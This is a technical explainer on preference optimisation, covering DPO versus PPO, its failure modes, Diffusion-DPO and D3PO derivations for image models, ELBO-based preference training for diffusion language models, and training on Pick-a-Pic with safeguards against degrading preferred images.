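Reinforcement learning has one structural advantage over DPO on stored pairs, because the reward model scores new answers that the policy generates during training. In the earlier example, the policy writes C 80% of the time, and the DPO loss on the stored pair of A and B does not penalise this. With PPO, most sampled answers would be C, which scores 0 against an average of 0.32. C's advantage would be −0.32 and A's 1.47, so the next updates would reverse the drift towards C. This works only if the reward model scores C correctly, and the policy can still overoptimise the reward.

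Early comparisons favoured PPO by varying amounts. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) reported that well-tuned PPO did better in all its tests, which covered dialogue and programming, and argued that DPO can favour answers outside its data. The paper's 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4% of a set of competition programming problems, against 16.4% for the older 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode, though the two were built on different base models. Ivison and colleagues found a smaller difference, with PPO ahead of DPO by at most 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 points in general ability.

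Developers can also run DPO online, by sampling new pairs from the current policy, labelling them and training again. This removes some of the difference, since the loss now covers answers that the policy writes. But *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that even with fresh samples and exact preference probabilities, one policy can have a lower DPO loss than another and still have a lower win rate.

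Reinforcement learning also has a version of the squeezing problem, since it too pushes down the probability of bad answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, where the strength of the push varies from token to token, and proposes a score to identify harmful tokens before each update.

#### Learning from failures

For tasks with a pass-or-fail check, a simpler alternative to both methods is to sample answers, keep those that pass and fine-tune on them. *Learning from Failures* (Sarangi and Sinha, November 2026) works out when contrasting successes with failures works better than fine-tuning on successes alone.

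Suppose a model writes one of three answers, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and these answers pass 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Its overall pass rate is 38%. Fine-tuning on successes multiplies each answer's probability by its pass rate and rescales, giving 0.47, 0.39 and 0.13, which raises the overall pass rate to 64%.

Sarangi and Sinha add a contrastive term to this. The term is zero once the success leads the failure by a margin δ, and a weight λ sets the strength of the imitation term. One version compares the policy's log-probabilities directly, and the other compares log-ratios to the starting model, as DPO does. They prove the following:

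- When a whole answer counts as one decision, both versions do at least as well as fine-tuning on successes, provided δ and λ are large enough. With a small margin, either version can do worse.
- The version with log-ratios never does worse than the starting model, whatever the settings. The version without them can.
- If the starting model already ranks answers in order of their pass rates, the log-ratio version is at least as good as the other. If it ranks them in reverse, as in the example above, the direct version is at least as good.

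For tasks with several decisions in sequence, such as those faced by agents that act in many steps, Sarangi and Sinha construct a case in which fine-tuning on successes beats both contrastive versions at every setting. Their proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and their contrastive term is a hinge rather than DPO's logistic loss. Their experiments on simulated decisions and document retrieval support combining fine-tuning on successes with the contrastive term, but don't compare the result with online reinforcement learning.

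### What recent language models use

Many developers now use both methods in sequence. Lambert's overview lists several open models:

| Model | Preference training |
|---|---|
| SmolLM 3 (July 2025) | DPO on reasoning traces after supervised fine-tuning |
| Olmo 3 (November 2025) | DPO on reasoning traces, followed by reinforcement learning |
| LFM2 (November 2025) | Length-normalised DPO on partly online data, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards |
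| Nemotron 3 (December 2025) | DPO combined with a classification loss, on data scored by a generative reward model |

The 2026 models LLM-jp-4 and Instella-MoE also went through DPO, while Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe relies on reinforcement learning.

Lambert thinks DPO produces a good model but not the best one. He suspects that it helps most when the training data come from many teacher models, and that it may help less in cleaner recipes. He adds that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models. He presents these as hypotheses, and they are consistent with the choices in the table but don't fully explain them.

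### Choosing a method and watching for failure

DPO is a sensible first choice when a developer has good stored pairs, limited computing power and a goal that no program can check, such as tone. If users rate single answers, KTO can use those ratings without pairing them. If a program can check the answers, fine-tuning on those that pass is a baseline that takes little compute, and reinforcement learning is the natural next step. Reinforcement learning is also worth the extra compute when the policy keeps producing bad answers that the stored pairs don't cover, provided that the reward model can score them reliably. If it can't, collecting new pairs sampled from the current policy is a better use of effort than changing the algorithm.

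Each failure has a different warning sign:

| Failure | Warning sign | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood displacement | Preferred answers lose log-probability on held-out pairs, and fresh samples get worse | Remove pairs with high CHES scores, or add an imitation term |
| Squeezing | The log-probability of the model's favourite tokens climbs quickly, and phrases repeat | Fine-tune on both answers first, or sample pairs from the policy |
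| Overfitting to certain-looking preferences | The log-ratio gap on training pairs keeps growing while held-out accuracy stands still | Stop earlier, or use IPO or conservative DPO |
| Inherited ranking errors | Implicit rewards rank the pairs correctly, but the policy still writes the rejected kind of answer | Lower β, or fine-tune on preferred answers first |
| Uneven comparisons | The policy's favourite answers change when the pairs are reweighted | Balance the kinds of pairs in the data |
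| Overoptimisation in reinforcement learning | The reward rises while independent human comparisons get worse | Stop earlier, or retrain the reward model on fresh answers |

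## Replacing the probability that a latent diffusion model cannot supply

For each preference pair, the DPO loss uses four log-probabilities, those of the preferred and rejected outputs under the policy and under the reference model. Calculating any of them for a latent diffusion model takes too much compute to be practical during training, so preference training for these models uses substitutes.

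### Two exact calculations and their cost

Each sampling step adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma_t$ to a computed mean, so the density of one step, $\pi(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)$, is a normal distribution and easy to evaluate. The density of a complete trajectory is the product of its steps. The density of the finished latent $z_0$ adds up all the trajectories that end there:

$$\pi(z_0 \mid x) = \int p(z_T) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)\; dz_1 \cdots dz_T$$

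Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 16,384 numbers per latent, so with 1,000 steps this integral has about 16 million dimensions. Averaging over randomly generated trajectories doesn't help, because almost none of them end near the given image.

The alternative is to make sampling deterministic. A trained denoiser also defines an equation $dz/dt = v(z, t, x)$ that carries noise to an image without fresh randomness, so each image has exactly one trajectory and there is nothing to add up. The density still changes along the way, because the equation pushes latents together in some places and spreads them out in others. The divergence $\nabla \cdot v$ measures the local rate of spreading, and integrating it along the trajectory gives

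$$\log \pi(z_0 \mid x) = \log p(z_T) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot v(z_t, t, x)\, dt.$$

Suppose a latent is a single number, and a small interval of values doubles in width on the way from image to noise. Sampling reverses this, halving the width and doubling the density, so the integral adds log 2 ≈ 0.693 to the log density.

For a real latent, the divergence is a sum of 16,384 derivatives, and computing them exactly takes about as many backward passes through the denoiser. With 50 solver steps, that is about 820,000 passes for one log-probability. Random probes can estimate the divergence with far fewer passes, but the estimates are noisy. Training would also need the gradient of this log-probability, and Lai and colleagues warn that differentiating through the whole sampling trajectory can make gradients vanish or explode. The two calculations also describe different samplers, whose densities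 agree only if the denoiser is perfect.

Both calculations give a density over latents rather than pixels. *AnyID* (2026), for example, encodes each video first, and its version of the DPO loss compares only the latents. Stable Diffusion's decoder outputs far more numbers than it takes in, so its possible outputs form a lower-dimensional surface in the space of all images and have no ordinary density over pixels.

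This is mostly harmless for DPO. The policy and the reference model share a decoder, so the factor that converts a density over latents into one over decoded images cancels from their ratio, provided that no two latents decode to the same image. Detail that the encoder discards is a bigger problem. If people prefer one of two portraits for its sharper eyelashes but the portraits' latents barely differ, the pair provides almost no training signal.

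### From whole trajectories to denoising errors

The standard substitute is Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023. It starts by giving a reward R to the whole trajectory $z_{0:T}$ instead of the image, and by penalising the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over trajectories. The optimum has a familiar form:

$$\pi^*(z_{0:T} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_{0:T} \mid x)\, e^{R(x,\, z_{0:T})/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

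If R depends only on the finished latent, summing both sides over the trajectories that end in that latent gives the RLHF optimum for images, so the change loses nothing in theory. Solving for R gives the implicit reward of a trajectory, and Z(x) cancels in the difference between the rewards of two images for the same prompt.

The log-ratio of a known trajectory is easy to compute. Both models start from the same distribution of pure noise, so the ratio splits exactly into steps:

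$$\log \frac{\pi(z_{0:T} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_{0:T} \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)}$$

But the people who made the comparison saw only finished images. Diffusion-DPO therefore averages over the trajectories by which the policy could have reached each image. Write $\Delta_t$ for the preferred image's log-ratio at step t minus the rejected image's. The loss on a pair is then

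$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{trajectories}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Delta_t\Big]\Big).$$

Lai and colleagues give three reasons why this is still impractical. The sampler runs from noise to image, so drawing trajectories that end at a chosen image takes a lot of computation. The distribution of those trajectories depends on the parameters being trained, which makes the gradients noisy. Each trajectory also requires hundreds or thousands of step densities from both models, for both images.

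Jensen's inequality removes the need for complete trajectories. The function −log σ is convex, so applying it before averaging gives a result at least as large as applying it after. If two trajectories have reward gaps of 0 and 2, the loss at the average gap of 1 is 0.313, while the average of the two losses is 0.410. The sum over T steps is T times their average, so the same argument lets the program draw one noise level per pair and multiply that step's contribution by T. Training then minimises an upper bound on the loss.

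The noisy latents should still come from trajectories that the policy would have followed to that image. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished latent, as in ordinary diffusion training. If the denoiser is perfect and the steps are small, both methods produce latents with the same distribution. The two distributions can diverge as preference training changes the policy, so the substitution is an approximation, and the result is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024) uses ≤ for Jensen's inequality and ≈ for the substitution. Other derivations, including the one in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025), make the substitution before applying Jensen's inequality.

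*Inversion-DPO* (2025) argues that the swap introduces large estimation errors. It proposes recovering a trajectory for each image by running a deterministic sampler backwards from it. This keeps the latents closer to what a model would produce, but the trajectories come from the reference model, so they too can become outdated as the policy changes.

What remains is to compare single steps. Given $z_0$ and $z_t$, the noising process implies a normal distribution for $z_{t-1}$. Its mean follows the sampler's formula, with the true noise ε in place of the predicted noise. Averaging the log-ratio of a step over this distribution therefore leaves only squared errors:

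$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z_{t-1} \mid z_t, x)}\right] = -\lambda_t\,(e - e^{\text{ref}}), \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{1}{2\alpha_t\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)} \left(\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\right)^2$$

Here $e = \lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, x) \rVert^2$ is the policy's denoising error and $e^{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's error on the same noisy latent. With subscripts for the preferred and rejected images, the Diffusion-DPO loss is

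$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-\beta T \lambda_t \big[(e_w - e_w^{\text{ref}}) - (e_l - e_l^{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big].$$

*Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) gives the loss in this form, with a general weight in place of $\lambda_t$. Developers often replace the weight with a constant, as *Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* notes.

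| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Reward trajectories instead of images | Same optimal images if the reward depends only on the finished image |
| Split the log-ratio into steps | Exact |
| Move the averages outside −log σ | Upper bound |
| Take noisy latents from forward noising | Approximation |
| Turn log-ratios into denoising errors | Exact for Gaussian steps |
| Replace $\lambda_t$ with a constant | Practical choice |

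Lai and colleagues simplify the loss further by dropping −log σ, which leaves a weighted difference of errors. Every pair then has the same weight, however well the policy already ranks it. The loss also has no lower bound, because the error on a rejected image can grow indefinitely. The version in the survey by Liu and colleagues keeps the logistic function.

There is a shorter way to describe the result. The evidence lower bound (ELBO) of a diffusion model never exceeds the true log-probability, and it can be estimated from forward noising alone:

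$$\log \pi(z_0 \mid x) \;\geq\; \text{ELBO} = C - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t\, \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, x) \rVert^2\big]$$

The constant C is the same for both models, so when the latents come from forward noising, the average log-ratio of the trajectories equals the policy's ELBO minus the reference model's. Diffusion-DPO thus replaces each of the four log-probabilities with an ELBO and then applies Jensen's inequality. Each ELBO is a lower bound on a log-probability, but the difference between two ELBOs does not generally bound the difference between the log-probabilities.

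### One training step in numbers

For each pair, the program encodes both images, draws a noise level and some noise, and adds the noise to both latents. Lai and colleagues use the same noise for the two images to reduce random variation. The policy and the reference model then each predict the noise in both latents, which takes four runs of the denoiser.

Suppose $\beta T \lambda_t$ is 5 and the errors are as follows:

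| Image | Reference model's error | Policy's error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Rejected | 1.00 | 1.10 | +0.10 |

The margin is −5 × (−0.10 − 0.10) = 1.0. The loss is −log σ(1.0) = 0.313, down from 0.693 before training, and the policy's predicted probability of the recorded preference is 73%. The loss would also be 0.313 if the error on the preferred image stayed at 1.00 and the error on the rejected one rose to 1.20, so the loss can fall without the model getting better at denoising preferred images.

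A value of β is hard to interpret unless you know whether the program sums or averages the squared errors. For a latent of 16,384 numbers, the sum is 16,384 times the average, so β must be smaller by that factor when summing to give the same loss.

The reference model also takes more compute in Diffusion-DPO than in DPO for language models, where it needs to run only once. In Diffusion-DPO, its error depends on the noise level and the noise drawn, so it normally has to run again at every training step.

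### The flow-matching form

A flow-matching model predicts the velocity $v = \varepsilon - z_0$, so velocity errors replace noise errors:

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(-B\big[(u_w - u_w^{\text{ref}}) - (u_l - u_l^{\text{ref}})\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad u = \lVert v - v_\theta(z_t, t, x) \rVert^2$$

B is the scale factor. If the errors in the example had been velocity errors and B had been 5, the loss would again be 0.313. *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an image model trained in this way on pairs labelled by people.

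On the straight line between image and noise, $\varepsilon = z_t + (1-t)\,v$, so a squared noise error is $(1-t)^2$ times the squared velocity error. A direct derivation therefore gives B a factor of $(1-t)^2$, which is 0.81 at t = 0.1 and 0.01 at t = 0.9. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025) tried this schedule and found that it worsened alignment and produced visual artefacts. Keeping B constant worked better, so the derivation is a poor guide to weighting the noise levels.

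Flow matching raises another difficulty. The derivation of Diffusion-DPO divides by the variance of each sampling step, which is zero in flow matching because the usual sampler adds no noise. *Linear-DPO* (2026) uses a noisy version of the sampler instead, so one derivation covers both diffusion and flow matching.

### Treating each denoising step as an action

*Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses another method, D3PO, to avoid computing the probability of the finished image. D3PO treats denoising as a series of decisions. The current latent is the state, the next latent is the action, and the known normal distribution of that step gives the action's probability.

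The policy generates two images from the same starting noise in 20 steps, and the program keeps all the latents. After a person picks the better image, D3PO applies a DPO loss at every step:

$$L_t = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(z^w_{t-1} \mid z^w_t, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^w_{t-1} \mid z^w_t, x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(z^l_{t-1} \mid z^l_t, x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^l_{t-1} \mid z^l_t, x)}\right)$$

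Each log-ratio compares how close the two models' predicted means are to the latent that the sampler reached. Suppose one number in that latent is 0.50, the reference model's mean is 0.40, the policy's mean is 0.45, and the step's noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The log-ratio is (0.10² − 0.05²)/(2 × 0.1²) = 0.375, so the policy is more likely than the reference model to take that step.

The argument for updating step by step is that it saves memory. Yang and colleagues estimate that a trajectory contains 20 to 50 latents and that training on each takes about 6 GB, even with a method that updates only a small set of added weights. Applying DPO to the whole trajectory at once would need more than 100 GB. However, because the stored latents are fixed, a program could avoid this by first adding up the log-ratios without keeping gradients, using the total to find the weight of the pair,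 and then going back through the steps one at a time. That would take more computation than D3PO but no more memory.

D3PO uses the policy's real trajectories, so it doesn't need the forward-noising approximation. But it does need the intermediate latents, which ordinary datasets of preferred and rejected images don't include. It also assumes that if a person prefers one image, every step of its trajectory is better than the corresponding step of the other. Yang and colleagues compare this to rewarding every move in a game that was won. An image with a better layout than the winner's could lose because of a malformed hand that appeared late in its trajectory, and D3PO would still train the policy away from that layout. *SEE-DPO* (2024) also points out that the assumption may be too strong.

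D3PO's theory also has a weak point after the first denoising step. In DPO, the normalising constant Z(x) cancels because both answers share a prompt. In D3PO, the constant would depend on the current latent as well as the prompt, so it cancels at the first step, where both trajectories start from the same noise, but not at later steps, where their latents differ. Yang and colleagues' formula for the optimal policy omits the constant.

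They also replace a trajectory's eventual reward with its expected value, and bound the resulting error in the preference probability. The bound is small only when the outcome is nearly certain. If expected rewards span a range of 2 and the outcome's variance is 0.1, the bound allows an error of 0.49 at 90% confidence, which is almost enough to move a probability from 0.5 to 1.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. Yang and colleagues first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on goals that a program can measure, such as image file size and an aesthetic score. D3PO saw only which of two images scored higher, but did nearly as well as reinforcement learning methods that saw the scores. They then used human choices to make images fit their prompts better, with 4,000 prompts in each of ten rounds. In a final test on 300 new sets of images, raters chose as follows:

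| Training | Share of human preferences |
|---|---|
| D3PO | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuning weighted by a reward | 18.7% |
| None | 14.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the preferred images | 11.0% |

In the experiments with human feedback, the policy from each round served as the reference model for the next. The KL penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved in each round, but not its total drift from the original model.

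### The same obstacle in text

Diffusion language models can't supply the probability of an answer either. LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, starts with every token of the answer masked and fills in the tokens over several steps. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so the probability of an answer is a single product of token probabilities. A masked diffusion model can fill in the same answer in many orders, and the answer's probability is the average over all of them. If the model fills in one token at a time, an answer of three tokens has six possible orders, and an answer of 100 tokens has about $10^{158}$.

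Like Diffusion-DPO, *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the four log-probabilities with ELBOs. It estimates each ELBO by masking some of the answer's tokens at random and measuring how well the model predicts them. These estimates are noisy, and the survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) describes the resulting instability as the main difficulty in preference training for such models.

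Noise in the estimated margin raises the average loss, even when the noise itself averages to zero. Suppose the true margin is 0, so the loss should be 0.693, but the estimated margin is +2 half the time and −2 the other half. The average loss is then (0.127 + 2.127)/2 = 1.127. This is Jensen's inequality again, and it applies to Diffusion-DPO, which uses a single noise draw per pair. Zhu and colleagues prove that the average error in the loss is at most the standard deviation of the estimated margin.

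The program reduces the noise in its ELBO estimates in three ways. It takes eight samples per ELBO instead of one, draws each at a different masking level, and gives the policy and the reference model the same masked answers. Sharing the masks requires no extra computation. If each model's estimate has a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a variance of 0.2, compared with 2 for independent estimates. Diffusion-DPO already does the equivalent by giving both models the same noisy latent. Averaging several noise draws before applying the logistic function would also tighten Diffusion-DPO's bound, but would require more denoiser runs.

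Training on 350,000 preference pairs improved LLaDA by 4.7 points on the GSM8K mathematics test, 3.0 on the HumanEval coding test and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, a test of general chat. A bound can therefore be good enough for useful preference training, despite the approximations.

The substitution also works without preference pairs. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, apply it to KTO, which trains on ratings of single answers. The implicit reward becomes the policy's ELBO minus the reference model's. KTO's baseline is a KL divergence, which is also intractable, so they replace it with the average implicit reward of the current batch. With a language model as judge, the trained model had win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% against the original LLaDA on two datasets. Each training example needs half as many model runs as a preference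 pair.

### When the bound moves and the probability does not

An ELBO equals the true log-probability minus a gap that is never negative. Training can change either part, so a lower ELBO doesn't always mean a less probable output.

Take a masked diffusion model that writes "light blue" in one of two orders, chosen at random. If it starts with "light", it produces the answer with probability 0.18. If it starts with "blue", the probability is 0.12. The true probability is the average, 0.15, and its logarithm is −1.90. The ELBO averages the logarithms instead, which gives −1.92. Now suppose training changes the two probabilities to 0.29 and 0.01:

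| | "light" first | "blue" first | True log-probability | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.18 | 0.12 | −1.90 | −1.92 |
| After | 0.29 | 0.01 | −1.90 | −2.92 |

The model produces the answer exactly as often as before, but the ELBO has fallen by 1.00. If this were the rejected answer in a pair and nothing else changed, the DPO loss computed with ELBOs would drop from 0.693 to 0.31 at β = 1, even though the policy's output had not improved.

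*DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning. The gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability is usually small at the start of training. If the gap is zero, it is at its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and the ELBO has the same gradient as the true log-probability. As updates open the gap, part of each further update changes the gap instead of the probability. The risk is greatest when training tries to make an output less likely, because making the model inconsistent can lower the ELBO without lowering the output's probability.

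A model that writes only two tokens, each either A or B, has four possible outputs, so every probability can be calculated and the gap measured exactly. When such a model was trained with FPO, which uses the ELBO in place of the log-probability, the gap grew substantially. It grew less, but still substantially, with SPG, which uses an approximate upper bound for outputs that score badly.

DiPOD adds a term to each update that raises the ELBO of the policy's own samples. Training a model on its own samples should leave its distribution unchanged while closing the gap. Here are the results for LLaDA on two mathematics tests and two kinds of puzzle, in per cent:

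| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO | 81.5 | 36.6 | 12.5 | 6.9 |
| FPO with DiPOD | 83.2 | 37.0 | 75.4 | 25.8 |
| SPG | 84.2 | 37.8 | 52.0 | 25.1 |
| SPG with DiPOD | 84.9 | 40.0 | 80.1 | 97.6 |

The gains on the puzzles are large, but Jiang and colleagues note that results can differ substantially between random seeds. Calculating the gap for a model of this size takes too much computation, so the added term may also help for other reasons, such as keeping the policy from changing too quickly.

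Zhu and colleagues consider the gap negligible for a well-trained model, which fits Jiang and colleagues' account of the start of training. DPO has some protection because a gap that is the same for the policy and the reference model cancels from the loss, so only changes in the gap matter. But DPO also pushes down the rejected output in every pair, the kind of update Jiang and colleagues consider riskiest. The same reasoning applies to latent diffusion models, although Jiang and colleagues experimented only on text and robot control. Adding DiPOD's term to training on stored images would also require fresh samples from the policy, which Diffusion-DPO does not otherwise need.

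## Training an image model on stored preference pairs

Diffusion-DPO needs only prompts, pairs of finished images and a record of which image people preferred in each pair. Large public datasets contain all of these, so developers can train an image model on human preferences without hiring raters or generating images, at least until they evaluate the trained model.

### Pick-a-Pic and its successors

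The best-known dataset comes from a web app that Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) describe in *Pick-a-Pic*. A user types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again until they change the prompt. The team also tried showing four images at once, and pairs without a tie option, but users were more engaged and agreed more when they saw pairs and could declare a tie.

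| Dataset | Comparisons | Prompts or images |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v1 | 583,747, including 71,907 ties | 37,523 prompts |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 851,293 after removing ties | 58,960 prompts |
| HPDv2 | About 798,000 choices | 434,000 image pairs |
| HPDv3 | 1.17 million | 1.08 million images with text |

Version 2 of Pick-a-Pic remains a standard dataset, and *FestDPO* (2026) uses it. Its images were generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and early variants of SDXL, a larger Stable Diffusion model, using classifier-free guidance at various strengths. Users usually preferred images made with a guidance scale of 9 to those made with 3. A model trained on these pairs may therefore learn the look of strong guidance along with anything else that users liked.

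Because the preferred image stays on the screen, several pairs for one prompt often share an image. Kirstain and colleagues therefore kept every pair for a test prompt out of the training data. Their test set has 500 prompts from 500 different users, with one pair each.

### One label for every noise level

Diffusion-DPO applies the same preference label to a pair at every noise level, but an image can win for reasons that noise removes. Suppose the winner has finer detail but the loser fits the prompt better. Heavy noise erases the detail and leaves only the rough layout, so the loser's noisy latent may be the better one to learn from.

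In *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in Pick-a-Pic v1. In nearly half of the pairs, the winning image scored lower than the losing one on an automatic aesthetic predictor. The winner also scored lower in about 40% of pairs on each of two measures of fit to the prompt, CLIP and VQAScore. In over 70% of pairs, it scored lower on aesthetics, CLIP or both, which is roughly the share expected if conflicts with users' choices on the two measures were independent.

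Many of the conflicts may be the predictor's mistakes, because in Kirstain and colleagues' tests an aesthetic predictor was no better than random guessing at predicting users' choices. These figures therefore don't show that half the labels are wrong. Human experts also found the choices hard to predict, scoring 68.0% on the test set against 56.8% for guessing. The scoring rule gives half a point when only the prediction or only the label is a tie. The experts didn't know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt.

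Filtering out the conflicts discards most of the data. When Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner was at least as good on all three measures, 101,573 of 511,840 were left. A reward model trained on them gave too much weight to aesthetics and too little to the prompt. The team settled on a looser filter, which let the winner score up to half a point lower on aesthetics and kept 168,539 pairs.

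### A training run

With a dataset in hand, the procedure is as follows.

1. Remove the ties and set aside some prompts for testing.
2. Encode every image into a latent. The encoder never changes, so the program can do this once and store the results.
3. For each pair in a batch, compute the four denoising errors at a random noise level, as in the earlier worked example, and update the policy.
4. From time to time, generate images for the held-out prompts with the old and the new model, using the same starting noise, and compare them.

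In *Diffusion-SDPO*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained for 2,000 steps with 2,048 pairs per step, or almost five passes through Pick-a-Pic v2. They used a learning rate of only $10^{-8}$ for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and $10^{-9}$ for SDXL. Developers still disagree about how to weight the noise levels. *ColorFLUX* (2026), a system for colouring old photographs, uses the factor $(1-t)^2$ from the flow-matching derivation, although a constant worked better in the video experiments described earlier.

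Stable Diffusion 3 is an early example of a major image model tuned this way. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) describes training a model with 2 billion parameters with DPO for 4,000 iterations and one with 8 billion for 2,000. The developers froze the original weights and gave each linear layer a trainable low-rank correction (LoRA), which is the product of two thin matrices. At the rank they used, 128, a layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has 512,000 numbers to train instead of 4 million. LoRA also removes the need for a second copy of the network, because switching off the corrections restores the reference model.

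People then compared images for 128 captions, with about three votes per comparison. Overall, they preferred the tuned models' images, which were generally more attractive and contained fewer spelling mistakes. ERNIE-Image is a more recent model trained with DPO, but much of the research on improving DPO still uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, which date from 2022 and 2023.

### Automatic scorers and human judges

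Most of this research measures success with automatic scorers. Kirstain and colleagues made PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into comparable vectors, on Pick-a-Pic with a Bradley-Terry loss. HPSv2 and ImageReward are similar scorers based on other human preferences. The plain CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, and the aesthetic predictor scores the image without using the prompt. A method's win rate is the share of prompts for which its image gets the higher score.

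PickScore is good at ranking ordinary models. It predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, better than the human experts. Across nine models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.917 with the experts' ranking, compared with −0.900 for FID. These results don't show that it can judge a model trained on Pick-a-Pic, because PickScore was trained on the same choices and may share the model's mistakes. PickScore also sometimes scores a prettier image higher than one that follows the prompt. A blind comparison by people on held-out prompts is better evidence, but few of the methods below were tested in a large one.

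### When the preferred image gets worse too

The Diffusion-DPO loss depends on how much better the policy denoises the preferred image than the rejected one, so the loss can fall while the policy gets worse at both. For example, if the scale factor is 5 and the error rises from 1.00 to 1.05 on the preferred image and from 1.00 to 1.40 on the rejected one, the margin is −5 × (0.05 − 0.40) = 1.75, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.160.

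This resembles likelihood displacement in language models. But a language model's probabilities must add up to 1, so when two answers lose probability, others gain it. Denoising errors have no fixed total, so a denoiser can get worse at both images without getting better at any other.

Fu and colleagues found that when Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained with Diffusion-DPO, the errors on preferred and rejected images both rose while the gap between them widened. PickScore and HPSv2 scores improved early on, then levelled off or fell, and the images developed oversaturated colours and odd textures.

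Their remedy is to limit the push on the rejected image. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two errors, η for the step size and λ for the weight on the rejected image. A small training step changes the error on the preferred image by approximately

$$-\eta\,\big(\lVert g_w \rVert^2 - \lambda\, g_w \cdot g_l\big).$$

If $g_w \cdot g_l$ is zero or negative, raising the rejected image's error doesn't increase the preferred image's error. If the product is positive, the preferred image's error doesn't rise as long as λ is at most $\lVert g_w \rVert^2 / (g_w \cdot g_l)$.

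Computing these gradients for the whole network lengthened a training step from 183 to 314 seconds. Fu and colleagues therefore replace each gradient with the difference between the predicted and the true noise, which the program already has, and multiply the limit by a safety factor 1 − μ. If the differences are (0.3, 0.1) for the preferred image and (0.5, 0.4) for the rejected one, the limit is 0.10/0.19 = 0.53, and μ = 0.6 reduces it to 0.21. This shortcut loses the guarantee that the error won't rise, but it added only one second per step and gave almost the same scores as the full calculation.

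The table shows average scores on the HPSv2 test prompts:

| Training | SD 1.5, HPSv2 | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SDXL, HPSv2 | SDXL, ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2697 | −0.05 | 0.2900 | 0.90 |
| Imitating the preferred images | 0.2838 | 0.66 | 0.2883 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2743 | 0.17 | 0.2927 | 1.02 |
| Diffusion-DPO with the safeguard | 0.2827 | 0.62 | 0.2938 | 1.03 |

The safeguard improved automatic scores most on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but plain imitation did slightly better there on both measures. The team used μ = 0.9 for that model, so when the two prediction errors are similar, the rejected image keeps only about a tenth of its usual weight and the method is close to imitation. On SDXL, the safeguard had better automatic scores than both imitation and ordinary Diffusion-DPO, though the gains were smaller.

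The safeguard added little to DSPO, a variant of Diffusion-DPO that already puts growing weight on the preferred image. It helped more on Ovis-U1, a newer 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. Ordinary DPO on 33,000 pairs raised that model's HPSv2 score only from 0.2986 to 0.2997, while DPO with the safeguard raised it to 0.3082.

The simplest precaution is to plot the errors on preferred and rejected images separately. Fu and colleagues suggest raising μ if the error on preferred images drifts upwards, and lowering μ if that error is stable but the gap between the two errors has stopped growing.

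### Images the model would not have made

Imitation helps Stable Diffusion 1.5 but harms SDXL, probably because many of the images in Pick-a-Pic came from models that are better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 but no better than SDXL. Some of the improvement that papers report on Stable Diffusion 1.5 may therefore come from training on better images rather than from learning which of two images people prefer.

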